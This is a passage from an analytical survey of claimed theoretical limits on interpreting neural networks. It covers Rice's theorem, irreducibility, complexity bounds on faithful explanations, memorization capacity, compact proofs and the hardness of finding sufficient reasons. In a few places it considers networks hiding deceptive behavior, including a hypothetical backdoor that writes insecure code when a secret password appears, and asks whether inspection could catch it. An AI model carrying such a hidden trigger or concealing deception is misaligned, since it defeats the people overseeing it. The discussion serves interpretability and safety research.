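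In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. The inference to AI models is doubtful because the conjecture concerns random circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson bring the conjecture closer to AI by showing that some wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as the test requires. But these networks are untrained, and the result holds only if the function each unit applies averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. This condition excludes ordinary ReLU units, which earlier research had linked to a bias toward simple functions.

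### Fidelity and the question

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a program can use it to compute all of the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. If a model approves an application with probability 73.1%, an explanation that gives 73% is not completely faithful. A theorem about complete faithfulness therefore can't show that readable explanations are too inaccurate to use. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

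In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) quote the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. They add that one must also choose how to measure precision. For example, a program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The formula n(n + 1)/2 predicts every output of this program but misdescribes its steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call the formula behaviorally faithful to the program but not explanatorily faithful, because explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. A proof that rules out one kind of faithfulness may leave the other possible.

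The inputs matter as much as the precision. In the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, two people predicted a ranking of social media posts almost perfectly by placing posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, but the algorithm counted first-person pronouns. The two rules happened to agree on the posts in the experiment, and we have no reason to expect them to agree on others.

How much an explanation must cover depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose a network with a billion weights decides which shares to buy, and a final line of code cancels any order above $10,000. Even if nobody can follow the weights, anyone who reads that line can tell that the system will never place a $20,000 order. But the line doesn't explain why the system bought a particular share.

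### Readers and numbers

Suzuki and Wang compare the size of AI models with how much a person can read or memorize. At 238 words per minute, a person reading nonstop would get through about 4 billion bits of English text in a year. A language model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, or about seven years of reading at that rate. The record for memorizing pi is 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits.

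These figures rule out the list of weights as an explanation for one unaided reader, but the limit depends on the reader. A thousand people could divide the list and read it in under three days, but none of them would understand the model afterward. At the same speed, one person could read a million-bit explanation in a little over two hours. That is more information than anyone has memorized from pi, but people with notes or a search tool don't need to memorize it. With an AI assistant, a reader might ask questions about an explanation far too long to read, but they would have to trust the assistant's answers or find a way to check them.

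Readers also bring concepts with them, so a theorem that counts every bit of a description as if readers knew nothing beforehand may overstate what they have to learn. In the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, people predicted about 80% or more of the choices of an algorithm that used a language model to rank posts by how factual they seemed. The algorithm's full description is very long, but "more factual posts come first" is enough to predict most of its choices for readers who already know what "factual" means. These readers were still wrong about some choices, so the result doesn't refute a theorem about complete faithfulness.

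Even a proof that meets the first six requirements may set a limit too low to matter. Suppose someone proved that an explanation of a network with n weights needs at least log₂ n bits. For a trillion weights, that is 40 bits, or about six characters. Unknown constants can also make a theorem useless. A lower bound of 500 bits minus a constant that could be 1,000 rules out no explanation, however short.

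### Rice's theorem

Some writers appeal to Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

The proof shows that such a procedure would solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever prints "approve". For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P without displaying its output and then prints "approve". Q prints "approve" if and only if P eventually stops, so running the checker on Q would determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

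In April 2025, Daley argued in the newsletter *Noetic engines* that this makes it impossible to account completely for the future behavior of a network capable of universal computation (one that can run any program). Daley supports interpretability research but thinks presenting full interpretability as an engineering problem gives the public a false sense of security.

Rice's theorem is too general to establish this. It rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, but we can still tell that the program "print 'refuse'" never prints "approve". The theorem also concerns deciding whether a program has a property, so it doesn't measure how well someone can understand a particular program.

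Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network with bounded inputs. One pass through the network takes a known number of steps, so it always stops. If a language model reads up to 1,000 tokens and there are 50,000 possible tokens, it has about 10^4,699 possible inputs. A computer with unlimited time could try them all and answer any yes/no question about the outputs. No real computer has enough time to do this, but Rice's theorem doesn't cover limits on computing time.

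Researchers who verify neural networks study this computational difficulty directly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) expresses many of their questions in linear real arithmetic, which can state, for example, that every input within certain ranges gives an output above a threshold. For the most common networks and questions, verification is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Under a standard assumption, no efficient method exists for all cases. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain hard to verify in practice.

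*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks that have only four units per layer and take four numbers between 0 and 1 as input. For a single pass, deciding whether any input in a given region leads to an output in another region is NP-complete. When each output is fed back in as the next input, the question of whether the network ever reaches the target region is undecidable.

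| Limit on the number of passes | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as a row of marks, one for each pass | NP-complete |
| Written in binary, so 100 digits allow about 10^30 passes | NEXP-complete (no efficient method for all cases, even without the standard assumption) |
| No limit | Undecidable |

The undecidable case requires numbers with unlimited precision. Bournez and colleagues store a Turing machine's endless tape in the digits of a number, and the network reads and changes these digits as it runs. On a real computer, four 32-bit numbers have only 2^128 possible combinations, so the sequence must eventually repeat. This makes the question decidable, although checking could take far too long.

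Rice's theorem could apply to an AI system that can write to unlimited storage and read its notes back. But we could still run the system on a given input for a million steps to find out whether it prints "approve" in that time. The theorem also wouldn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular system is safe.

### Computational irreducibility

A system is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to predict its behavior than to run it. In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park argues that an advanced AI interacting with its environment will plausibly be irreducible. If so, studying its internal details is unlikely to give reliable predictions of its behavior in new situations. Park compares such systems to ecosystems and brains, and gives as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to model the brain that Park believes failed because of irreducibility.

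The comparison is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that trained networks are irreducible. The project may have failed for other reasons, such as poor management. Researchers can also copy a neural network exactly, repeat an experiment on it as often as they like and change any single weight, none of which they can do with a brain.

Some questions about a system can be easy to answer even if its detailed behavior is irreducible. In a simple cellular automaton, all the cells in a row update at once, each according to its own state and those of its two neighbors. Changing one cell can have unpredictable effects, and there may be no way to find the row's state after a million steps without running them all. But the change can't affect a cell 1,000 places away in fewer than 1,000 steps. Similarly, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting its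 moves.

Park accepts that coarse-grained models, which leave out most of the detail, can make reliable predictions of limited scope. The disagreement is therefore about which questions need fine detail. Park expects that detecting an intention to deceive is one of them, but this is a guess about future networks, and irreducibility alone doesn't show whether it is right.

Park also points out that someone could know a network completely without knowing everything about the environment in which people will use it. This is a sound objection to promises of perfect prediction, but it applies equally to the alternative of running the AI and watching what it does, unless the test environment matches the real one exactly.

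### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues by contradiction. If we could fully explain a large language model, some set of human-readable rules would describe its behavior on all inputs. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so the rules can't cover everything the model does. Cheng concludes that the model's valuable abilities are exactly those that no such rules capture.

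The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The historical evidence concerns programs that people wrote from what specialists could tell them, but the proof requires a claim about every possible set of readable rules, including rules that researchers might discover by studying a trained network. The failure of the earlier programs doesn't show that every set of readable rules must fail.

Cheng also gives no measure of readability. A network's calculations are a list of simple instructions to multiply, add and compare numbers. If that list counts as readable rules, a rule set as capable as the model already exists. If it doesn't, Cheng has to specify what makes rules readable and then prove that no readable set is good enough.

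Even if the proof worked, the conclusion would be too strong. Suppose a model has 100 valuable abilities and readable rules can describe 99 of them. No set of readable rules would describe the whole model, but most of its valuable abilities would still be explainable.

Cheng also gives an argument that doesn't depend on the history of expert systems. Human language and logic are discrete, while skills such as a butcher's depend on many continuous variables that all affect one another. Cheng infers that rules can only approximate such skills. But two planets also affect each other continuously, and a few equations describe their motion very accurately. Interaction between variables therefore doesn't rule out a short and useful description. If Cheng objects only that the description isn't exact, Cheng needs to say how much accuracy is necessary.

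Cheng considers three ways in which AI might help with explanation, and rejects each of them:

- A language model can't explain itself, according to Cheng, because Gödel's theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. But Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove. It doesn't prevent self-description, and there are programs that print their own complete code.
- A larger AI could explain a smaller one, but Cheng objects that something would then have to explain the larger one. That isn't necessary if we can check the answer. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 without knowing how a computer found the factors.
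- People and AI could work together, but Cheng replies that neither can fully explain itself. A person doesn't need a complete theory of their own brain to understand a rule for approving loans, however.

These replies show that the three routes are logically possible, but AI may still fail to explain large models. For example, checking an explanation may be much harder than checking a multiplication. Cheng still values interpretability research as a way to understand parts of a model and reduce dangerous blind spots.

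### Vaintrob's reply to blanket arguments

Vaintrob has answered several general arguments against interpretability. He aims only to refute the claim that interpretability can't help in nearly any realistic future, and for that he needs to describe just one plausible future in which it helps. He doesn't claim that any of his examples is more likely than not.

One argument is that a network's weights could hide deceptive behavior so well that no feasible method would find it. Vaintrob accepts that such networks are possible in principle, but doubts that ordinary training produces them. He compares this to software verification, where no method can verify every possible program, but engineers do verify some complex programs that people use.

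Another argument is that nobody will understand a large network down to its individual neurons. Vaintrob agrees, and doesn't think such detailed understanding would be desirable. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand by treating it as balls and rods, without tracking the crystals in the steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities, such as strain. If neural networks are similar, researchers might detect deception by monitoring a few high-level behaviors.

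He finds a third argument more convincing, which is that dangerous AI may arrive before these methods are good enough. This is a prediction about the speed of research, so no theorem about explanations would settle it.

Vaintrob's reply succeeds against claims that interpretability can't work, but it provides little evidence that interpretability will work. Engineers understand the physics of bridges well enough to know which details they can ignore. Nobody has shown that deception in a neural network can be separated from small-scale details in the same way.

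### The opposite conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They start from the possibility that a network uses alien concepts, which people could not understand however well they were explained. A new concept that people can learn is not alien. If alien concepts account for most of a model's behavior, interpretability research may be fundamentally limited.

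The strong version of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behavior of an intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to "some explanatory complexity class". The weak version claims this only for most of the important behavior. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. The principle is modeled on universal computation. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps a mind that can understand explanations of a certain complexity can likewise understand any other mind of the same class.

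A person can simulate a model without understanding it, though. Running a language model with 7 billion weights takes roughly 7 billion multiplications per token. At ten seconds each, a person with a pencil would need about 2,200 years to produce one token, and could still not know why the model chose it. If following the steps counted as understanding, the principle would be true of every neural network but useless.

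Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the principle and leave it to others to define an explanatory complexity class. Until someone does, the principle is almost impossible to refute. If researchers found a network that nobody could understand, a defender could reply that it belonged to a higher class.

If the class is fixed in advance, one important behavior that depends on an alien concept would refute the strong version. Refuting the weak version requires showing that people can't understand most of a model's important behavior, which requires a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring it by the share of variation in the model's behavior that an explanation accounts for.

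Repeated failures to explain a model would be evidence against the principle but wouldn't refute it, because a better explanation might exist. A refutation would have to show that no explanation can reach a stated fidelity, even for a reader with all the help the principle allows. Disproving the no-coincidence conjecture wouldn't be enough either, because a random circuit has no explanatory knowledge to extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a disproof of even the weak version of the principle should lead interpretability researchers to reconsider what they work on.

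## How short can a faithful explanation be?

An exact explanation of a model can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the same thing. The more patternless information the model has stored, the longer that program must be, because a short rule can replace a pattern but not a patternless list. An explanation that is allowed some mistakes can be shorter, depending on how many it may make and on which inputs.

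### The complexity gap

Rao's central theorem compares a model f with an explanation g, both treated as functions. If K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g differs from f on at least one input. The proof takes two lines:

1. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f.
2. K(f) would then be at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation makes at least one mistake. Suppose a bank's model for the twenty-box loan form follows the rule "approve if box 3 is ticked", except on 1,000 forms that have no pattern. Specifying which 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible forms are exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, so K is at least roughly that large. The short rule leaves out every exception and still matches the model on about 99.9% of the forms.

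Rao also derives a lower bound on the worst-case error. This bound is the smallest amount by which a wrong output could differ from the correct one. For yes/no decisions, it is one whole mistake. But if the output is a number that can take any value, there is no smallest difference, so the bound is zero.

K(f) can also be far smaller than the list of weights, because a short training recipe may reproduce a network exactly.

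### Inputs that never occur

Rao extends the result to average error, with a lemma that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero. The lemma is false if some inputs never occur.

Suppose a model for the ten-box form refuses every form with box 1 empty and follows a patternless table for the other 512 forms. The model's K is about 512 bits. If every real applicant leaves box 1 empty, the explanation "refuse everyone" has an average error of zero and is only a few bits long.

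Rao's proof includes inputs that never occur. Rao replaces the model's behavior on them with something simple, then argues that this simplified model plus a list of corrections would describe the original in fewer than K(f) bits, which is impossible. But the corrections here are 512 patternless decisions, which take up as many bits as the simplification saved, so there is no contradiction.

The gap in complexity can therefore be as large as we like without losing fidelity on real inputs. We can ignore the rest of the table when studying how the model treats ordinary applicants, but not when checking for hidden behavior, because an attacker may submit a form that no ordinary applicant would.

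### Functions chosen at random

A function with no pattern is hard to explain even approximately. Rao proves this with a counting argument, which is easy to follow for the ten-box form.

1. Fix an explanation, then choose the model's table of 1,024 decisions by tossing a fair coin for each. On average, the explanation agrees with 512 of them.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent random results is likely to stray from its average. It gives a probability of at most e^(−128), or about 2^(−185), that the explanation agrees with 768 or more decisions.
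3. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) descriptions of at most k bits. By the union bound, the probability that any of them agrees with 768 or more decisions is at most 2^(k+1−185).
4. For k = 170, this is 2^(−14), and it stays below one in a thousand up to k = 173.

So for all but about one in a thousand of the possible functions, every description of up to 173 bits is wrong about more than a quarter of the forms.

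Rao states the theorem for much longer descriptions, up to nearly the full length of the table (about 1,014 bits here, minus a constant), but that can't be right. If 200 bits are enough for the instructions, a 1,000-bit program can store 800 of the decisions. Even if it got all the other 224 forms wrong, its error would be only 22%.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. There are about 2^1015 descriptions, each with a probability of about 2^(−185), so the union bound is about 2^830. Rao treats this product as tiny, but an upper bound above 1 is useless here because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The argument works only for descriptions up to about 0.18 times the length of the table.

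Rate–distortion theory, which Rao also uses, gives the approximate length needed for other levels of error. If a random table has N entries and the explanation may be wrong about a share D of them, with D below ½, it needs about N(1 − H(D)) bits, where

H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

| Permitted error | Approximate bits needed for a random table of 1,024 decisions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 |
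| 1% | 940 |
| 5% | 730 |
| 10% | 540 |
| 25% | 190 |
| 40% | 30 |

Accepting an error of 10% almost halves the length of the explanation, even for a patternless function. This figure is for random functions, not trained models.

### Smooth functions

Many models output a number that changes gradually as the inputs change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r. Rao approximates any such function whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1 by dividing the input space into small cubes and recording one output value for each.

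With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, a function of two inputs needs at most 64 cubes, and a function of ten inputs needs at most 16^10, or about a trillion. This bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but a particular function may have a much shorter explanation.

Rao also states a lower bound on the error of short explanations for every Lipschitz function, but the bound does not hold for all of them. A constant function and the function that outputs its first input are both counterexamples, since very short programs compute them exactly. The Lipschitz condition limits how much a function can vary, but the proof assumes that the function does vary that much.

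The bound does hold for some Lipschitz functions, and for these a counting argument gives a much stronger result. We divide the ten-dimensional input space into 4^10 = 1,048,576 cubes with sides of ¼. In each cube, the function is zero at the faces and either rises steadily to 0.125 at the center or falls steadily to −0.125. The center is 0.125 from the nearest face, so the function satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1.

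Each of these bumps can point up or down, which gives 2^1,048,576 functions. Any two of them differ by 0.25 at the center of some cube, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are fewer than 2^1,048,576 descriptions shorter than 1,048,576 bits, so at least one function has no explanation that short. However, the directions of that function's million bumps follow no pattern, and we have no reason to expect training to produce such a function.

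Real data may also occupy only a small part of the input space. Rao shows that the length of an explanation then depends on the dimension of that part. For example, if inputs of 1,000 numbers lie on a ten-dimensional surface, dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives roughly 10^10 cubes to describe instead of 10^1000.

Explanations of a single decision can be shorter still. If L = 1, the output changes by at most 0.1 within 0.1 of an applicant, so a single number describes the model well enough there. Rao claims that for wider regions the length grows only with the logarithm of the radius. But the proof uses a program that returns the right value for each part of the region, and it omits the bits needed to store those values. For the whole input space, the claim would contradict the bumps example.

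### A trilemma for regulators?

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. For yes/no outputs, this follows if "negligible" means no mistakes on any input and people can't understand descriptions above some length. But Rao also assumes in the proof that the unavoidable error becomes substantial as the model grows more complex, which need not happen. The 1,000 exceptions in the bank's model take about 11,500 bits to describe, but leaving them out causes an error of only 0.1%.

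Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be impossible to satisfy, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. The wording Rao quotes sets no limit on an explanation's length or error, so the theorem doesn't show that compliance is impossible. Rao has better support for advising regulators to state how complex an explanation may be and how much error it may contain, with separate limits for each purpose and the inputs that matter to it.

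### Explaining one answer

Suzuki and Wang study models that give probabilities to many possible answers, as language models do. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Let |e| be the length, in bits, of a completely faithful explanation of its behavior on that prompt, and let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. They prove that

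−log₂ Q(y | x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. The first term, averaged over prompts and correct answers, is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program for the answer. A computer can calculate the probability of every answer from a completely faithful explanation. It can then divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, each as long as that answer's probability. Specifying a point within the segment for y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the point together identify y, so their total length can't be much less than C(y | x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

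Suppose the correct answer is a patternless string of 1,000 bits, and the model gives it a probability of ½. The first term is then 1 bit, so the explanation needs about 980 bits, minus the constant. Suzuki and Wang call their result a quadrilemma because an AI can't combine a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications.

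For a single prompt, however, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. A program can store the answer and print it, so C(y | x) is at most the answer's length plus a constant. Anyone who can read a 300-word answer can also read an explanation of about that length. Averaging over prompts doesn't change this. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the explanation for any one prompt, up to a constant, but this still doesn't require it to be much longer than the longest single answer.

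The inequality also allows a short explanation when the model picks at random among many good answers. Suppose a prompt has 2^1,000 equally good answers and the model picks one at random. Each answer has a probability of 2^(−1,000), so the first term is 1,000 bits, and the explanation can be "picks one at random". But if only one patternless string is correct, a good model gives it a probability close to 1, and the explanation has to contain the string.

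For this reason, Suzuki and Wang measure the complexity of individual answers, not of the probability distribution behind them. They show that a very complex distribution can have a simple substitute that predicts almost as well. They start with a simple distribution and move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another that has no short description. Anyone with a program for the new distribution could find the second answer by comparing the two distributions, so the new distribution must be complex too. The simple distribution still predicts almost as well as the new one.

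### Explaining a model that knows many facts

We can get a stronger bound by considering many answers together, because an explanation of the whole model has to account for all of them. Suppose a model correctly answers 10 million factual questions, each answer contains 50 bits of information, and the list of answers has no description shorter than 500 million bits, even given the questions.

Given an exact explanation of the model, a short program can go through the questions and print every answer. The explanation and this program together describe the list, so the explanation needs at least 500 million bits minus a constant. That is 62.5 megabytes, or about six and a half weeks of nonstop reading at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. If the model gives each correct answer a probability of only ½, identifying the answers takes one more bit per question, so the minimum falls to about 490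 million bits.

This bound also applies to partly faithful explanations. Suppose the explanation gives 9 million of the answers correctly. We could recover the complete list by adding corrections, which would take about 4.7 million bits to identify the million wrong answers and 50 million to replace them. The explanation must therefore contain the other 445 million bits, or about 56 megabytes.

The result still depends on which questions the explanation must answer. If people ask about only 100,000 of the facts, an explanation that answers those questions exactly may need only 5 million bits.

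Real facts often contain fewer than 50 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that an organization's founding year contains about 9 bits, because it is easy to narrow the date to about 500 possible years but not to work out which is right. Ten million facts of that size would take up about 11 megabytes.

Li also found evidence that language models can't compress facts much. On a test of 1,400 factual questions, the scores of 93 models with public weights rose roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter counts (R² of 0.91). Newer models did not recall significantly more than older ones of the same size. According to Li, they have improved at skills such as reasoning, and a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion on general benchmarks.

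### How much can a network memorize?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits of random data a network can store. They trained small language models on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 704 bits. If a string can be encoded in 104 bits using a trained model's predictions, the model has memorized the other 600.

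As the training set grew, the total amount the models memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much the models could memorize.

Other estimates are lower. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of weights added to an existing model, and measured 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on one language model. That figure may be too low, because training was short and the measure ignored partly learned strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on its own small transformers and found 0.78 or 0.83 bits, depending on how the researchers fitted a line to the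 results.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 500 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 140 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 250 million |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | at least 2.0 | at most 250 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 to 0.83 | 600 to 640 million |

Measured capacity therefore depends heavily on the type of network and how researchers train it. Better training might let a network store more, so Morris and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound.

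A network may also have memorized less than its capacity allows. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion patternless bits, although this extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize individual passages until they run out of capacity. With more data, the models memorize less about each passage and learn more general patterns, which may have much shorter descriptions. To apply the bound to a particular model, we would have to measure what it has stored.

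### Does a table of facts prevent understanding?

Suzuki and Wang assume that very long explanations can't be interpretable. They consider one possible exception, a long text that repeats itself, and reply that a short program could replace it. A table of facts is a harder case for them because it has no shorter replacement but is still easy to use. Anyone who knows that a telephone directory lists names alphabetically understands how to look up a number, and memorizing the millionth entry wouldn't improve that understanding.

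An explanation of a language model might similarly consist of a short account of how it finds and uses facts, and a very long table of the facts. The 62.5-megabyte minimum applies to the two parts together. A reader couldn't memorize every answer, but could study the account and consult the table when necessary. So I think the stored-information bound is a poor argument that people can't understand how such a model works.

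The table could still hide something important. Suppose the model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain 50-bit password. This rule might look like another patternless entry in the table, and a reader who consulted only a few entries would probably miss it. A computer could check all 10 million entries for a particular property, such as whether each answer is a year, but someone would first have to know which properties to check.

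Neural networks also don't store their facts in a separate table. Li divides a model's parameters among facts, procedures and language to account for its capacity, but this doesn't provide a way to find each part. Li cites work in which researchers located and edited individual facts inside transformers. This suggests that some separation is possible, but not that they could remove every fact and leave a readable procedure.

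The bound also doesn't determine how long the procedure must be. It could be short, or it could depend on millions of details that have no pattern and that a reader can't look up one at a time. The success of newer, smaller models suggests that older models used more parameters than their capabilities required. But even 7 billion parameters are far too many to read, and nobody has proved how much further the description could shrink.

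### Measured trade-offs in compact proofs

Compact proofs use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with little computation. They measure the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in trained networks.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to test exhaustively. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

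The researchers found that the models use attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each part of its input. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one would. The models then copy the numbers they attend to, so the largest usually determines the output.

They used this explanation to design 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy. The simplest is to run the model on every input. A second method checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because the researchers proved that if the model is right on certain of these inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The shortest proofs don't check combinations of three numbers; they rely on the whole explanation and assume the worst case for everything it leaves out.

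| Proof | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 2^47 (140 trillion) |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 (34 million) |
| Best of the short proofs listed | 70.2% | 2^21 (2 million) |
| Similar short proof without one refinement | 34.9% | 2^21 (2 million) |

The second method needs about 4 million times less computation than the first, and its bound is only 4.6 percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 points.

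The refinement in the third row shows how understanding a model can improve a bound with about the same amount of computation. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. When the number is 1, the parts are 0 and 10, and when it is 2, they are 10 and 0. The score is always 10, but a proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues knew which parts of the model depended mainly on which numbers, so they could group the parts to avoid much of this loss.

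More faithful explanations also tended to give better bounds. Some of the short proofs describe all of the attention with a single trend, in which larger numbers get more. Models that followed this trend more closely tended to get higher bounds from the same type of proof, but the relationship was loose (R² of 0.41 for the type where it was clearest).

An explanation can be correct even when its proven bound is low. The models with a proven accuracy of about 70% are actually right almost every time. Much of the difference arises because a proof must account for the worst way small errors could combine. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified several matrices inside the model, each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was so much larger than the actual one that the bound became useless.

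They speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a short explanation could be accurate even though every proof of its accuracy is long. These measurements also don't establish a minimum, because they come from the proofs the researchers found. A better method might give a higher bound with the same computation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can use compact proofs to grade causal explanations from any source, and cite later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. The original experiments involved only one-layer networks and a toy task. For larger models, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting figures would be more realistic but no longer guaranteed.

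## How hard is it to find a faithful explanation?

A short, faithful explanation of a model may exist but take too long to find. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how much the computation needed grows with the size of the model. For many kinds of explanation, they have proved that no method is fast for every neural network, if certain widely believed assumptions about computation are true.

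### NP-hard problems and the level above

A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains yes/no problems for which a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence. "Does this network ever approve a loan?" is in NP because anyone can confirm a "yes" by running the network on an approved form. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. For coNP-complete problems, a "no" is quick to check given the right evidence. For example, one refused form shows that the answer to "Does this network approve everyone?" is "no".

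The level above NP, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Even a correct choice may be impossible to confirm quickly, because there are too many cases to try. Counting problems, such as finding how many forms a network approves, have their own class, #P, which researchers believe is even harder.

The proofs that place a problem in one of these classes need no assumptions. But concluding that an NP-hard problem has no fast method requires assuming that P differs from NP. If P and NP were equal, the problems in Σ₂ᵖ would have fast methods too. Concluding that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than anything in NP requires the stronger assumption that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ.

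### The fewest inputs that fix a decision

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. A minimum sufficient reason has the fewest inputs. Suppose a bank approves a three-box form if box 1 is ticked or boxes 2 and 3 are both ticked, and an applicant ticks all three. Box 1 is the minimum sufficient reason for the approval, since ticking it is enough on its own.

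| Boxes held fixed as ticked | Forms still possible | Forms the bank would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| Box 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Box 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Boxes 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 |

Box 1 alone guarantees approval, so it is the minimum sufficient reason. Boxes 2 and 3 together also guarantee approval, but neither does so alone. Together they are therefore a subset-minimal sufficient reason, although not the smallest one.

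A subset-minimal reason is often easier to find than the smallest reason. We can start with all three boxes fixed and go through them one at a time, releasing a box only if the guarantee still holds without it. If we release box 1 first, we end with boxes 2 and 3. If we release box 3 first and then box 2, we end with box 1. To be sure of finding the smallest reason, we may have to compare a great many sets, since 100 boxes have about 10^30 subsets.

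### Decision diagrams, linear classifiers and networks

Barceló and colleagues determined how hard four questions are to answer for three classes of models. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches may rejoin. Linear classifiers are weighted-sum rules like the earlier one for the loan form. The multilayer networks consist of ReLU units. In the table, "easy" means that the problem is in P.

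| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the remaining inputs lead to approval? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

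The third question is easier to answer for linear classifiers than for decision diagrams because we can rank the inputs by importance. Suppose four boxes have weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, approval requires a sum of at least 6, and an applicant ticks the first three. Fixing box 1 guarantees a sum of 5, which is the most any single box can guarantee but is not enough for approval. Fixing box 2 as well guarantees 8, so the smallest reason has two boxes.

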